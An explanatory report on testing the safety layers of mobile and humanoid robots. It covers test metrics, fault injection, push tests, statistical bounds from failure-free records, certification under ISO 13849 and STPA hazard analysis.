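|---|---|
| 1 | Written information with example situations and the principles of operation |
| 2 | Interactive training |
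| 3 | An explanation of the system's latest action, on request |
| 4 | An answer about what it would do in a hypothetical situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation adapted to the user and the situation |

On this scale, the construction robot's answers to "Why did you stop?" match level 3, and those to "What if I step back?" match level 4. Point (g) seems to require a robot to announce its plans without being asked, which is closer to level 5, where the risk of overloading the operator is greatest.

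The levels give manufacturers a definite target and account for the separate needs of bystanders. However, an assessor checks whether the robot has the feature, not whether people draw the right conclusion from it. In one case in the gearbox experiment, about half the participants drew the wrong conclusion from a true explanation.

A better test would measure understanding directly, with the manufacturer showing operators a message and asking what the robot will do next, why, and where it is safe to stand. If only 80% of operators could answer correctly, the chance that 14 randomly chosen operators would all do so is about 4%, so a perfect result would be fairly strong evidence that more than 80% understand the message. Testing every message this way would take time, but a warehouse robot that uses fixed templates may have only a few dozen. A robot that generates new wording for each stop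 would be much harder to test.

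## How safety layers are tested on real machines

A manufacturer needs to know whether a robot detects danger, whether its fallback works, how often it stops unnecessarily and whether operators understand its messages. A robot can score well on one of these and still have a serious weakness in another. The worst failures are so rare that a test may never produce one.

### What a fair test reports

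Suppose a care home compares two monitors on its soup carrier. With each monitor, the robot makes 100 deliveries and meets people 1,000 times, and 20 of these encounters are dangerous. Monitor A stops the robot at every encounter, while monitor B stops it only when a collision seems likely. These results are invented:

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
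| False stops | 980 of 980 harmless encounters | 49 of 980 |
| Average time from danger to standstill | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Stops that spilled soup | 10 of 1,000 | 1 of 68 |
| Stops after which the robot resumed without help | 700 of 1,000 | 61 of 68 |
| Deliveries completed without help | 3 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Bystanders who knew why it had stopped | 35% | 80% |

Monitor A misses no hazards, but a robot that never moved would score just as well on that measure. With monitor A, the robot delivers almost no soup and spills ten times as much of it.

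*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes measuring the safe-success rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot finishes its task without an unacceptable violation. If monitor B missed its one hazard during a completed delivery, that delivery was an "unsafe success", and the rate is 92%. The survey also recommends reporting the severity of each violation, because an average can give a hard collision the same weight as a trivial one.

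Tests can easily leave out the harm that a fallback causes, because it happens after the monitor has detected the problem. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a proposal from Amazon Robotics, sets targets that at least 95% of interventions succeed and fewer than 2% create a new hazard. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) measured this kind of harm on a Unitree G1 humanoid. When the motors produced no torque during a fall, the robot's body and joints experienced higher accelerations and forces than with any of the active responses, and the contact force peaked above 400 newtons several times.

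### From recordings to the workplace

Engineers usually start with cheap, harmless tests and move towards realistic ones. Each setting has its own blind spots:

| Setting | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Missed hazards and false stops in identical situations | How anyone would have reacted to a stop |
| Simulation | Behaviour in thousands of dangerous situations | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
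| Hardware with dummies or force sensors | Real forces, delays and braking distances | What people do |
| Laboratory trials with people | Understanding, reactions and recovery | Severe or very rare failures |
| Field use | Wear, habits and unplanned situations | The true rate of rare failures, unless the record is very long |

The LabGuard test described earlier replayed 100 laboratory scenarios, which gave counts of missed dangers and false alarms. But the people in it were recorded, as in the simulated tests of the robot arm's shield, so they could not react to what the robot did.

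A simulator can show what happens after an intervention. *SafeFall* (2025) describes more than 5,000 simulated falls of a humanoid, at starting speeds of up to 4 metres per second. A learned protective response reduced the highest contact and joint forces in most falls, compared with a mode that only damped the joints. Repeating this many falls with a real machine would be impractical. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), an unprotected humanoid suffered damage such as cracked housings, broken circuit boards and jammed motors after one or two hard falls. But the forces in a simulated fall depend on how the simulator represents the floor and the joints, so engineers have to check some of them against real falls.

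In fault injection, engineers cause faults on purpose, either in simulation or on hardware. They might delay a camera's images, weaken a motor, cut the network or let the computer overheat. The survey recommends checking whether the robot detects the fault, contains it and chooses a suitable fallback. It also advises grouping test cases by cause, because 500 variations on a dirty lens test only one cause.

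To pass Negri's fault-injection test, a robot must slow to 0.5 metres per second or less within 2 seconds, every time. A robot that slows evenly from its top speed of 2 metres per second covers 2.5 metres in that time. That distance is acceptable when a sensor is slowly losing accuracy, but too long when a sensor fails as somebody steps in front of the robot.

Hardware tests replace the person with an instrument. To measure contact force, engineers drive the robot into a gauge whose spring and padding imitate the stiffness of a body part, then compare the peak and lasting forces with the limits for that part. Thumm and colleagues tested their arm with a certified gauge of this kind. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* measured pressure on the surface of a falling humanoid. A soft covering reduced the area under more than 10 megapascals of pressure from 675 to 143 square centimetres.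 This is evidence about damage to the robot, and estimating the harm to somebody underneath would require dropping the robot on an instrumented dummy.

Only trials with people can show whether a bystander understands a stop or walks over to help. Tusseyeva and colleagues' 48 participants ranked the faster, rerouting arm as the least safe, which a force gauge could not have shown. But ethics rules limit such trials to harmless failures, and a few dozen participants are unlikely to include someone who grabs the arm if only one person in 500 would do so.

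Field use includes everything the other settings leave out, but its results are the hardest to interpret. According to the survey, a record without injuries may reflect short exposure, cautious use or luck.

### Push tests for robots that balance

Two laboratories that test the same robot should get the same result. In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) ran a standard positioning test three times each on an industrial arm and a G1 humanoid. The arm's average displacement was 0.017 millimetres in every run, while the humanoid's varied substantially between runs. Part of this variation comes from the humanoid itself, but a certificate based on a single run would still depend on which run was used.

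Push tests used to be even less consistent, because researchers shoved robots by hand, kicked them or poked them with hockey sticks. In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) used a machine from crash research that drives a 6.4-kilogram ram with compressed air, and the ram's speed stayed within 0.1 metres per second of the expected value. They hit an earlier Digit 36 times from the front as it walked on the spot under three control programs.

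A harder hit did not always have a worse result. Under one program, Digit recovered from a hit at 3.214 metres per second and lost its balance at 3.216. Under Agility Robotics' own program, it lost its balance at 3.89 metres per second, recovered at 4.23 and lost it again at 4.26. The position of its feet at impact may explain some of this. Engineers therefore need enough hits at each strength to estimate the probability of a fall, rather than increasing the force until the robot falls and treating that as its limit.

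The test measured how well Digit kept its balance but didn't measure the consequences of a fall. A line to an overhead rail kept the robot from reaching the floor, and foam protected its sensors. To test a safety layer, engineers would also have to record whether the robot detected that it was falling and what it did next.

Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, developed a way to make repeated tests agree, which Weng presented at a robotics conference in 2025. It has three steps:

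1. Calculate the number of pushes before testing starts, instead of stopping when the result looks steady.
2. Test risky pushes more often than they would occur in reality, and weight the results to correct for this.
3. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bands, starting from a random point that all the laboratories share, and report the middle of the band that contains the estimate.

Suppose two laboratories estimate the probability of a fall at 0.31 and 0.34. If the bands are 0.29 wide, as in the paper's test of a simulated two-legged robot, both laboratories report the same number unless a boundary falls between their estimates, which has about a 10% chance.

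In that test, each run used 10,939 pushes, and all 35 runs gave the same answer for each of two control programs. With the usual method of stopping when the estimate looked steady, the riskier program was ranked as safer in 35 of 1,225 comparisons. The test trades precision for this agreement. It guarantees only that the reported risk is within 0.2 of the true risk, so it could easily fail to distinguish a robot that falls after 5% of pushes from one that falls after 15%. The work improves the test and not the robot, as Weng says in Iowa State University's *The value of physical intelligence*.

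Pushing a real humanoid 10,939 times is impractical. With 30 trials, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 25 percentage points. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) narrows this interval by using simulations to predict each real result in advance. Only the real results count as evidence, so a poor simulator can make the interval wider than necessary but does not invalidate it. The test data included real pendulum blows to a four-legged Unitree Go2. Across the experiments, the intervals were about 32% narrower than those from established methods with up to 30 trials, but only 10% narrower with up to ten, when a narrower interval is most needed.

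The pendulum test followed a draft from the standards body ASTM. According to *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023), ASTM began work on the draft in June 2023 because no standard existed in this area. It was still a draft when Chen and Weng wrote in August 2026.

### How much a clean record proves

A few trials can show that a robot usually works. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021), for emergency robots, requires at least ten repetitions without a fault to show 80% reliability with 80% confidence. This helps in choosing a robot to cross rubble, but a safety layer that fails one time in five is unacceptable.

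For rarer failures, engineers count hours. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

A single dangerous failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. The same rule applies to trials, and gives the figure of about 4% for the delivery robot whose backup intervened 70 times without a breach.

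Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation for Digit (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). The table compares this with two trials that Amazon Robotics has proposed for its warehouse robots, assuming that the Amazon robots run around the clock and that nothing dangerous happens in either trial or in Digit's operation.

| Record | Hours | 95% upper bound per hour |
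|---|---|---|
| Proposed pilot: 10 robots for 30 days | 7,200 | 42 in 100,000 |
| Digit's reported operation | 65,000 | 4.6 in 100,000 |
| Proposed field trial: 120 robots for six months | 526,000 | 0.57 in 100,000 |
| Hours needed to show one in a million | 3,000,000 | 0.1 in 100,000 |

The last row matters because of ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. It grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. Industrial robots often need level d, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Digit's record is about 46 times too short to show a failure rate that low. A fleet of 150 robots working 20 hours a day would need 1,000 days to collect enough hours.

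Even the figure of 4.6 is a best case. Agility's total gives the hours but not the number of dangerous failures, and because the robots worked behind barriers, the relevant *n* for robots sharing an aisle with people is close to zero. Digit 5 also has new legs and motors, so hours from earlier models may not apply to it. A fleet record can also miss failures of the safety layer, because nobody notices a failed sensor until someone walks in front of it.

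### How certification fills the gap

For certification, engineers calculate the failure rate of a safety function from its parts and how they are connected, instead of testing it for three million hours.

Suppose the circuit that stops a robot fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, ten times too often for level d. Engineers add a second circuit and an hourly self-test that stops the robot if either circuit has failed. The robot then loses its protection only if both circuits fail within the same hour. If the failures are independent, that happens about once in 10 billion hours. If 2% of failures disable both circuits at once, for instance because they share a power supply, it happens about once in 5 million hours, which still meets level d.

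The calculation works because a manufacturer can measure how often a relay fails by switching hundreds of them until they wear out. It also depends on engineers having listed everything that can go wrong, and on shared failures being as rare as they assume. Assessors therefore examine the design and the development process as well as the numbers.

A learned person detector doesn't fit this method, because it can miss somebody even when every chip is working. Its error rate depends on clothing, posture and light, so manufacturers can't list it on a data sheet. If the detector misses a crouching worker, a second copy would miss the same worker. Negri argues that the classical standards rest on three assumptions that fail for large fleets of AI-based robots: that engineers can fully specify the robot's behaviour in advance, that they can list its faults, and that they need to validate it only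 once.

Negri's own target for the detector, catching at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios, shows the size of the gap. If somebody stepped within a robot's braking distance once an hour, a detector that only just met the target would miss one person every 50 hours on average. Level d covers something different, limiting failures of the safety function to one in a million hours, but meeting that limit would be little assurance of safety if the detector missed people that often. One solution is to have a simple certified laser scanner trigger the final stop and use the learned detector for earlier, gentler responses. This suits a wheeled robot better than a humanoid that has to reach into shelves.

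Independent inspection may also help. NVIDIA reports that its Halos laboratory is accredited by ANAB, a US accreditation body, to evaluate robotic AI against recognised safety requirements. Agility is building Digit's person detection on NVIDIA's hardware and Halos software, so the laboratory belongs to a supplier of the kind of system it inspects. Accreditation covers the laboratory's impartiality as well as its competence, but inspectors still need a threshold for passing a system, and the Machinery Regulation doesn't set a limit on how often one may fail to detect people.

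The survey recommends an assurance case, a structured argument that links a narrow claim to its evidence and assumptions. A claim might cover one version of a robot, with one gripper, in aisles of a certain width. If the company changes the gripper, it can see from the argument which tests it has to repeat.

### Hazards in which nothing breaks

Negri used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find failures that a list of broken parts would miss. In STPA, engineers map which part of the system controls which, then ask when each command could be dangerous because it is missing, wrong, badly timed or too long. Finally, they work out what could cause each case.

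Negri applied this to a design for a warehouse robot with a lidar, a depth camera and a learned detector, and found nine unsafe control actions. One is a false stop. Another is restarting too soon, when the detector has regained its confidence but a person is still 0.8 metres away. These are some of the causes that the analysis suggests. They are scenarios, not recorded accidents:

| What changes | What happens |
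|---|---|
| The lidar's signal-to-noise ratio falls from 35 to 18 decibels | The detector becomes less accurate, and no alarm sounds |
| The lighting becomes bluer | Accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months |
| The fleet grows to 50 robots on a design for 20 | The delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds |
| 15 people and eight other robots are nearby | Every component meets its specification, but the total delay reaches 116 milliseconds |
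| Another robot passes | It blocks the lidar for 67 milliseconds, and a person enters the blind spot |

These changes matter but are easy to overlook. The new lighting more than quadruples the detector's errors. With the extra delay in the larger fleet, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 32 centimetres further before it reacts, while a person walking towards it covers another 25. A protective distance that was correct for 20 robots would be more than half a metre too short.

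Negri's remedy is a supervisor that monitors drift, delay and weakening sensors, and slows the robot in steps rather than only allowing full speed or an emergency stop. An additional rule starts an investigation when a safety metric worsens by more than 5%. If the detector's accuracy fell steadily, this rule alone would take more than two months to raise an alarm. The robot also cannot count the people it fails to detect, so somebody needs to measure its accuracy independently, for example by moving a dummy past it every week under the same conditions.

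The presentation marks all eight of its safety requirements as met, but this refers only to the design. In March 2026, simulation was still under way and neither trial had a date. The ten-robot pilot could reveal problems with lighting or worn sensors if it ran for longer than 30 days. Finding a delay that appears only when 50 robots share a system would require the larger trial or a deliberate overload test.
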